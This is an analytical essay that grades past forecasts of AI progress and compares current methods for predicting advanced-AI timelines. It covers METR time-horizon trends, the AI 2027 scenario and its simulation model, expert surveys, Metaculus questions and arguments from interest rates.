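On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. The record was then just under five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and she added a few because progress seemed to have sped up recently. She gave an 80 per cent chance that the figure would be below about 40 hours.

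Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. It solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra withdrew the forecast in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*. She no longer found it plausible that AI agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and her new guess was a horizon of more than 100 hours.

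In November, Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, very close to the forecast Cotra had abandoned and far below the 100 hours she replaced it with. The comparison is loose because METR used new, harder tasks, while Cotra's 100-hour forecast was for tasks like the old ones. Still, she may have read too much into one impressive model.

Cotra also listed five things that AI would probably still be unable to do by the end of 2026. One was writing, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By July an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in geometry, a result Wiblin discusses in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*. Cotra expected to be right about four of the five, so this result alone does not make her list a bad forecast.

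Mowshowitz reported Ryan Greenblatt's forecast that AI would speed up research 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026. That is well below METR's estimate of about 1.9 for Anthropic. *My picture of the present in AI* shows how a forecaster can arrive at such a low figure. It estimates that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but AI progress as a whole only about 1.15 times as fast, because engineering is just one part of research. Greenblatt's forecast was probably too low for Anthropic, although the bottom of METR's range is 1.3, the top of his. It would have been too high for Google DeepMind, which reported no significant speed-up.

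### Predictions that came too early

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that AI would read medical images better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Ten years later, hospitals still want more radiologists, and following Hinton's advice would have made a shortage worse. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed about 55 per cent more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, and American training programmes offered a record number of places. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also talk to patients, advise other doctors and take responsibility for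 the diagnosis, so better image analysis would not have made them unnecessary.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Wiblin reports that in mid-2026 Anthropic said Claude was writing 80 per cent of its code. Amodei's forecast therefore failed even at a company with a strong incentive to use AI, though it was still much closer than a forecast that programmers would keep writing most code themselves.

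Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy still called AI agents "slop" and expected them to take another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying newer agents, he described them as a powerful alien tool that was transforming his profession. Altman's forecast seems to have been too early, but by less than most critics would have guessed in October.

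Greenblatt has also expected too much. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, he wrote that he had thought very fast progress that year was plausible, which might have brought horizons of eight hours by that month. GPT-5, released the same month, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Greenblatt cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25 per cent to 15.

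He then forecast that horizons would double about every 170 days for the next two years. Starting from GPT-5, that gives roughly 15 hours by late November 2026, compared with the 27 hours that METR measured on its new tasks. By then he had raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 to just under 30 per cent, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. His estimate had fallen by two-fifths and then nearly doubled in little more than a year. Some of that movement was a reasonable response to new evidence, but he and Cotra may both have given too much weight to the latest few months.

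### Is there a pattern?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that AI becomes more impressive as fast as optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as sceptics predict. If he is right, forecasters would tend to underestimate AI's test results and overestimate its adoption.

The record gives some support to the first half. The 2022 tournament and the survey for 2025 together covered nine test or competition results. Forecasters were too low on six, close on two and too high on one. But all four tournament forecasts were too low, probably for the same reason. In the later survey, two forecasts were too low, two were close and one was too high, which is roughly what unbiased forecasters would produce. Forecasters may have learned from their earlier mistake, or the survey may have attracted optimists.

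The second half, that people overrated adoption in 2025, is harder to defend. Revenue is the best measure of adoption in these forecasts, and it was nearly twice what optimists predicted. It is an imperfect measure of usefulness, though, because customers may pay for tools that turn out not to help them.

Predictions that AI will take over an entire kind of work tend to give dates that are too early. Simon predicted this for all jobs, Hinton for radiology and Amodei for writing code. The weak links that hold back the economy could explain the pattern, because AI can't fully replace workers until it can do the hardest part of their job. Forecasters who extrapolate from the part AI already does well will therefore expect replacement too soon. This explanation fits radiology well, but three cases are too few to establish a rule.

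The *State of AI Report*, a yearly review of the field, offers a larger sample. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) grades 69 of the report's one-year forecasts since 2018 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Ten of the 18 forecasts labelled "research" were hits (56 per cent), compared with 23 of the other 51 (45 per cent), but a gap that size could easily be chance. Grading forecasts also cannot reveal most underestimates, because it leaves out advances that the forecasters failed to imagine.

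Extrapolating a trend can also mislead, because the result depends on the period chosen. Wiblin calculated that Anthropic's revenue would multiply 85-fold in a year at its recent growth rate, and warned against taking this literally. Revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May 2026, and the pace of those few exceptional months would have brought it to about $140 billion by the middle of the third quarter. The actual rate for the quarter was $68 billion. In 2025, by contrast, forecasts that extrapolated from years of slower growth had been far too low.

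### Why the record is hard to read

Few of the most important questions have answers yet. The tournament's next large group of questions will resolve in 2030. Amodei also said in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years, which cannot be proven wrong before 2030.

Vague wording makes other forecasts difficult to score. Anthropic expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* had to define the term more precisely before putting the chance of this at about 6 per cent. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, described such a system in August 2025 as "buildable end of 2026", according to *Yes AI continues to make rapid progress*. He could defend that forecast even if nobody had built the system by then, because "buildable"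 only means that it could be built.

Generous grading can make a wrong forecast look right. The State of AI Report predicted in 2021 that a small model would match the best score of 90.88 per cent on an image-recognition test with a tenth of the parameters. The report counts this prediction as correct, but the model it cites scored 89.53 per cent with about a fifth of the parameters. Sometimes a forecasting question no longer applies. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of AI's power to persuade people, but OpenAI stopped rating persuasion in April.

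People also remember predictions because they were striking. Simon's has its own page, *Herbert A. Simon*, on AGIRecord, a website that collects such forecasts, and *This week in The History of AI* credits it to the wrong book. Most of the computer scientists Donald Michie surveyed in the early 1970s were more cautious than Simon and did not expect human-level AI until well into the twenty-first century. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), by Armstrong, Sotala and a third author, analysed five famous predictions, which are a poor sample of what most researchers believed.

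Timing also biases the record of known failures toward forecasts of early dates, because those dates pass first. A 2016 prediction that AI would replace radiologists by 2026 has already proved wrong, while a prediction that it would take until 2070 could still prove right. The bias reverses when something happens sooner than expected, as with the mathematics gold medal, because every forecast of a later date becomes wrong at once.

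People who make accurate short-term forecasts may be no better than others at predicting the next decade. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on the long-term risks to humanity. In the survey for 2025, respondents who expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later.

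## What forecasters now predict, and how they arrive at it

Current forecasts of advanced AI run from 2027 to the next century. The dates differ partly because forecasters use different methods and partly because they are predicting different events.

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has defined several of these events. An *automated coder* is an AI so good at programming that a leading developer would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. A *superhuman AI researcher* is an AI that a developer would choose over the world's best human researchers if the developer could use only one or the other. Other forecasters predict human-level AI, which some define as matching top experts at all mental work and others define to include physical work too. Economists usually forecast economic growth, which may not rise until long after such systems exist.

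### Extending a trend

The simplest method needs only a starting value, a doubling time and a target:

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target / starting value)

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues measured 50 per cent time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours and a year is about 2,000, so the longest horizon would have to double 2.6 times to reach month-long tasks and 6.2 times to reach year-long tasks. The table projects when each would happen, counting from 20 November 2026.

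| Doubling time | Basis | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Guess after one unusually strong model | February 2027 | May 2027 |
| 3.6 months | METR's latest figure | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| 131 days | Models since 2023, enlarged task set | October 2027 | February 2029 |
| 196 days | All models since 2019 | April 2028 | March 2030 |
| 14 months | Spending on compute stops rising | December 2029 | February 2034 |

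METR has measured three doubling times for the length of tasks that AI can complete. Depending on which one is used, the forecast date for month-long tasks varies by about seven months, and the date for year-long tasks by up to a year and a half. Requiring 80 per cent success instead of 50 adds about 2.3 doublings if METR's curve keeps its usual shape, which means a delay of eight months at the fastest measured pace and 15 at the slowest.

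The first row comes from *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Between February and April 2026, Anthropic's best score on its own capability index rose by about eight points, a gain that had previously taken roughly six months. The essay converted this jump into a time horizon of 87 hours and considered a scenario in which horizons then doubled every month, exceeding 11,000 hours, or more than five years of work, by the end of 2026. The essay called this scenario unlikely, and the 27 hours measured for public models in November suggests that it was right. Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7, had already returned to the old trend.

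Extrapolation assumes that whatever drove the trend will continue. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the present pace will slow once developers can no longer expand reinforcement learning cheaply. Its author still took the pace as a sign that human-level AI was about three years away, which would be early 2029.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasters should instead start from what AI does inside the companies that build it. His figure for OpenAI in October 2026 is a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80 per cent success. If horizons grew from there at METR's latest pace, AI could do month-long tasks in the summer of 2029, or in late 2031 at the slowest measured pace. Starting 33 times lower delays the date by only five doublings. His finding that horizons on real work also grow more slowly would matter more, but four months of data from one company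 cannot establish a growth rate. Critics have also told Naam that some of the tasks may be impossible and that Anthropic, which has published much less, may be far ahead.

### Compute anchors

Before there were useful trends in what AI could do, Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate how much computing an AI would need to be "transformative", which she defined as changing the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020) was for years the most influential forecast of its kind.

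Cotra estimated that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second. A 32-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds, so training an AI would take about 10^24 operations if it requires as much computing as growing up, and about 10^41 if it requires as much as all the evolution that produced the brain. Cotra gave most of the weight to figures in between, which she derived from the compute needed to train a neural network about as powerful as a brain. She then projected when a developer could afford each amount and averaged the results, which gave a median date of about 2050.

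The growth rates in her model now look much too low. She assumed that chip performance per dollar would double roughly every two and a half years, that better methods would halve the compute required every two to three years, and that spending would double every two years after 2025. Together these multiply effective compute by about 2.5 each year, so a ten-billion-fold increase would take 26 years. The same increase would take nearly ten years at the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate, and about six at Epoch AI's latest rates.

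In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040. She did so partly because she had come to think that an AI able to automate AI research would be transformative enough, and that developers could train one with less compute than she had assumed.

The larger problem is that the anchors differ by a factor of 10^17, so the answer depends on how much weight the forecaster gives to each. Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that brains and computers use their resources so differently that we can learn almost nothing about one from the other. Developers have since passed the lowest anchor, which is the estimate for a human upbringing. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Ryan Greenblatt's guess that Mythos Preview took about 10^27 operations to train, a thousand times that estimate. The model was not transformative in Cotra's sense, which is evidence against the lowest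 anchor but does not rule out the others.

### "AI 2027" and its record

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* as a story in which a fictional American company automates coding early in 2027 and has superintelligence, AI far beyond the best human experts, by the end of that year. They wrote it one period at a time, using trends, war games and expert advice to work out what would plausibly happen next.

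Many readers took the year in the title as the group's central forecast. It was the single most likely year, but the authors' medians were later because they saw a large enough chance of a long delay. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had a median of 2030 for an AI slightly stronger than an automated coder. The group's model gave December 2028, but he distrusted it and chose a later date.

The scenario contains enough numbers to check. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which it later revised to 75 per cent:

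- The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5 per cent, against a forecast of 85.
- OpenAI's revenue reached a yearly rate of about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion.
- OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, about four months later than the scenario had such valuations.
- Time horizons at 80 per cent success grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the group's 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the graph it had published, which contained an error.

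The average obscures a low result on the measure most important to the scenario, how much AI speeds up AI research. By the group's own estimate, that speed-up was only 17 per cent of what it had predicted, mainly because it now thought AI had helped less in early 2025 than it had believed when writing the scenario.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the overall pace by August 2026 at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's. The group thought its early-2026 chapter, on coding automation, had been accurate, but its mid-2026 chapter less so, because China had apparently not merged its AI companies' projects into one national effort. Chinese models trailed the American leaders by about four months on the Epoch index, close to the scenario's six months.

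### Simulating AI research

The group replaced its first model with a simulation called the AI Futures Model, which tracks how labour, compute and algorithms change over time. In the simulation, human researchers and AI improve the algorithms. Better algorithms and more compute then produce a more capable AI, which does more of the research. The group runs the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs to get a range of dates.

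The model also requires an assumption about how capable an automated coder must be. At first the group expressed this as a time horizon, but nobody knows which horizon would be long enough. In August the group added two other methods. One extrapolates the leading developer's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the capability index, to the level at which the group guesses coding would be automated. The group prefers the other method, which uses the *coding uplift*, or how many times faster AI makes a developer's programmers.

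A simplified version of the uplift method fits in one line. If *U* is the uplift today, the part due to AI is *U* − 1, and the method assumes that this part doubles at a steady rate:

time to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (*U* − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's head, guessed that the uplift was 2, that its doubling time was five months and that an automated coder would need an uplift of 20. Those guesses give 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table counts from mid-August 2026 and shows how the date changes with other guesses that have some support.

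| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (Anthropic's staff survey) | 3.5 months | May 2027 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 (top of METR's early-2026 trial) | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 (bottom of the same trial) | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because one person guessed the inputs to all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may unconsciously have chosen values that confirmed their views. Brendan Halstead, another member, thought the model was too confident, so he lowered the 70 per cent chance it gave him of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60 per cent.

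The group's predicted dates have moved both earlier and later. Early in 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was late 2029, and in April he moved it up to mid-2028, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports. The largest change came in November, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic.

### The November revision

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave only a 50 per cent chance of one before 2029. The forecasters' estimates of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35 to 65 per cent. These forecasts concern what is technically feasible and assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

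They reached the date in several ways. Extending the recent rise in models' *research taste*, or skill at choosing experiments, gives July or September 2027. Anthropic has published the share of its research tasks that AI does at each level of independence, and extending those figures gives late 2027. Extending staff reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. For the full simulation, they kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026, a figure based on their reading of METR's report. Half of those runs reach a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027.

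The simulation is the weakest of these. Before METR's report, the group's most aggressive version put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 below 4 per cent. If the report is right, the model was badly wrong about 2026, and selecting the few runs that happened to match the report does not fix the model. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, which it thinks more realistic, the predicted dates moved later.

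All the estimates also depend on the figure of 1.7. It is roughly right if Anthropic's pace has doubled and other causes explain a fifth of the gain, because 2 / 1.2 is 1.67. If other causes explain half of the gain, the figure is 2 / 1.5, or 1.33. It is also about 1.3 if other causes explain a fifth but the pace has risen only 1.4-fold, as METR found when it included models from all developers. At 1.7, the world is five months ahead of "AI 2027", but at 1.3 the group would have had much less reason to change its forecast.

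Others also find Anthropic's graph of automated tasks persuasive. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the graph records tasks that people already do, and the last few per cent may be much harder to automate than the rest.

Thomas Kwa of METR built a version with far fewer assumptions, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a simplified AI Futures Model. He divides human research labour by the share of tasks that AI cannot do. If AI does 90 per cent of tasks, each researcher gets through ten times as much. The automated share rises along an S-curve as effective compute grows, and research output also depends on compute for experiments. Kwa's median forecast for when AI would do more than 99 per cent of AI research was late 2032.

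Kwa chose cautious assumptions, including that AI never becomes better than people at choosing what to research. The weakest part of his model is the S-curve, because nobody has measured how much extra compute it takes to go from automating half of research to automating nearly all of it. He published the model in February 2026, nine months before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

### Asking experts

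The largest survey of AI researchers, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reached 2,778 people in 2023. Respondents estimated either the probability that an event would happen by certain years or the years by which its probability would reach certain levels. Grace's team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the combined forecast gave machines a 10 per cent chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047.

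In the previous year's survey, the median answer to the same question was 13 years later. The median date for automating all jobs moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116, according to Sarma and colleagues. Such large changes suggest that many respondents had no settled view. Most AI researchers do not study forecasting, and the survey did not require them to explain how machines would get from one stage to the next. The answers also predate reasoning models and useful AI agents, so they are now mostly of historical interest.

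The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, avoids some of these problems by questioning the same people repeatedly. It began in 2025 with about 340 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from AI companies, together with superforecasters and members of the public. For one question, they estimated the chances of three possible worlds at the end of 2030. In the fastest, AI can outdo any human software engineer, do years of research in days or weeks and develop new cancer treatments by itself. In the slowest, AI is a useful assistant. In results published in late 2025, the average expert gave the fastest world a 23 per cent chance and the slowest a 28 per cent chance. Experts also expected AI to assist with about 18 per cent of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4 per cent in late 2024.

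A panel like this depends on its members' judgment, and the recent record is discouraging. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public greatly underestimated progress, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests reading the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months, and says his own forecasts were also too slow. But progress in those 18 months was unusually fast, so anyone who habitually predicts fast progress would have scored well, whether or not they had good reasons.

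### Prediction platforms

On the website Metaculus, anyone can forecast an event and revise the forecast later. The site combines the forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones, and scores forecasters once the result is known. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) requires a single system that can pass a demanding conversation test, write programs, answer exam questions in many subjects and assemble a complicated model car with robotic arms.

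| When | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 2062 |
| February 2025 | April 2030 |
| February 2026 | April 2033 |
| April 2026 | 2032 |
| July 2026 | November 2030 |

The first and fourth figures come from O'Neill and colleagues, the third from Longterm Wiki's copy of the page, and the last from Metaculus itself. Most of the fall in the Metaculus date came before 2025, although people often describe it as steady. The median then rose by three years and fell again, and the date forecast in July 2026 was seven months later than the one forecast in February 2025.

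The model car may be part of the reason, since a person could expect AI to automate all office work in 2028 and still doubt that a robot will handle small, unfamiliar parts by then. Forecasters in February 2025 were also very unsure. The middle half of their dates ran from October 2026 to April 2038, so a shift of three years is well within what they already thought possible.

A second question is about *weakly* general AI, which does not require a robot. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median forecast of January 2026, about 25 years sooner than forecasters had expected in early 2020. By July 2026, the median had moved to September 2027. The criteria include odd requirements, such as learning an old video game, that developers don't have much reason to meet in one system. The date may therefore slip even as AI becomes more useful,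 because a platform's forecast depends heavily on the rules for settling the question.

### What interest rates imply

Investors who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save now. They would rather borrow and spend, and interest rates must rise until enough people are willing to lend. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that real interest rates, which exclude inflation, therefore show whether markets expect explosive growth. The standard formula is

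*r* = *ρ* + *θg*

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is expected growth in consumption per person and *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With *ρ* at 1 per cent and *θ* at 1, growth of 2 per cent implies an interest rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 20 per cent implies 21. Expecting AI to kill everyone should also raise rates, because saving for a future one will not see is pointless. Long-term real rates have stayed low, so the three economists conclude that markets do not expect either outcome soon.

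The argument is much better at ruling out that investors confidently expect a jump in growth than at ruling out that they give one a modest probability. Suppose investors think growth will either stay at 2 per cent for 30 years or jump to 20 per cent after ten years. A bond that pays out in 30 years is worth far more to them if growth stays slow, so its price depends mostly on the slow case.

| Chance investors give to explosive growth | Real yield on a 30-year bond |
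|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.2% |
| 90% | 9.9% |

A 10 per cent chance of explosive growth raises the yield by only a third of a percentage point, which ordinary changes in government borrowing could easily hide. In 2025 long-term American inflation-protected bonds paid roughly 2.5 per cent. That yield is hard to reconcile with most investors expecting explosive growth, but they might well have thought it possible.

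In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined how American bond yields changed around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if the releases had made investors expect faster growth. In the standard model, the fall means that investors came to expect slower growth in consumption, or to think extreme outcomes, good or bad, less likely.

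There are other explanations. Investors may have expected an even better model, so that an impressive release still disappointed them. There were few releases, and other economic news came out in the same weeks. People who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which lowers interest rates even if the economy is about to grow quickly. The new goods that AI makes possible, such as treatments that lengthen life, could also make future money more valuable instead of less.

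Markets may also be wrong. Someone sure of explosive growth could bet against long-term bonds, but might lose money for years before other investors agreed. If rates do rise, AI may be the cause even if investors don't expect explosive growth, because companies borrowing a trillion dollars for data centres compete with other borrowers for savings.

### Forecasts of slower change

Slower forecasts also have weak points. Whitfill and colleagues forecast that models will be able to do month-long tasks in 2033, but this date depends on compute growth slowing from about 2028. At METR's latest doubling time, models would reach such tasks in September 2027, before the slowdown starts. Whitfill and colleagues' argument now applies better to year-long tasks and to doing tasks with high reliability.

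O'Neill and colleagues point out that low economic estimates such as Acemoglu's are based only on models like GPT-4, not on those that will exist later in the forecast period. They think economists and AI researchers disagree about growth largely because most economists do not expect human-level AI at all.

In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median economist expected the American economy to grow by less than 5 per cent a year even if AI advanced rapidly. These economists expect bottlenecks and slow adoption to limit growth, and Narayanan and Kapoor give the same reasons for predicting that the transformation will take decades. Their weakest assumption is that AI itself will do little to remove these obstacles.

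### The forecasts side by side

The table groups the main forecasts by what they predict. A date is a median unless the entry gives a probability.

| Event | Forecast | Made | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long software tasks, 50% success | September 2027 to April 2028 | November 2026 | METR's measured doubling times, extended |
| Month-long software tasks, 50% success | 2033 | 2025 | Whitfill and colleagues |
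| Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI research fully automated | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 | 2026 | Greenblatt |
| AI research more than 99% automated | Late 2032 | February 2026 | Kwa |
| All white-collar work automatable | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Fastest of three scenarios for AI | 23% by the end of 2030 | 2025 | LEAP experts |
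| General AI, including a robotics test | November 2030 | July 2026 | Metaculus |
| Machines better at every task | 2047 | 2023 | Grace and colleagues |
| All jobs automated | 2116 | 2023 | Grace and colleagues |
| Productivity gain from AI | 0.55% over ten years | 2024, repeated in June 2026 | Acemoglu |

Several of these forecasts are compatible. AI could automate its own research in 2027, fail the Metaculus robotics test until 2030, and still have raised productivity little by then if companies were slow to reorganise. Some forecasts may also differ by decades only because they were made at different times. The researchers surveyed in 2023 might give a much earlier date now.

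But some forecasters do disagree about the same event. Kwa predicts near-complete automation of AI research about five years later than Lifland and colleagues predict a superhuman AI researcher. Greenblatt, who follows the same evidence closely, thought full automation by the end of 2028 unlikely. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. These forecasts differ mostly because the forecasters disagree about how much AI was already speeding up research in late 2026 and how hard the last parts of research will be to automate.

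Forecasts for 2027 have the advantage of being testable soon. Lifland and colleagues will have been wrong if leading developers still depend on human researchers at the end of that year and nobody has deliberately slowed them down. A forecast of human-level AI in 2047 will not face such a test for two decades, although faster progress could prove it wrong much sooner.
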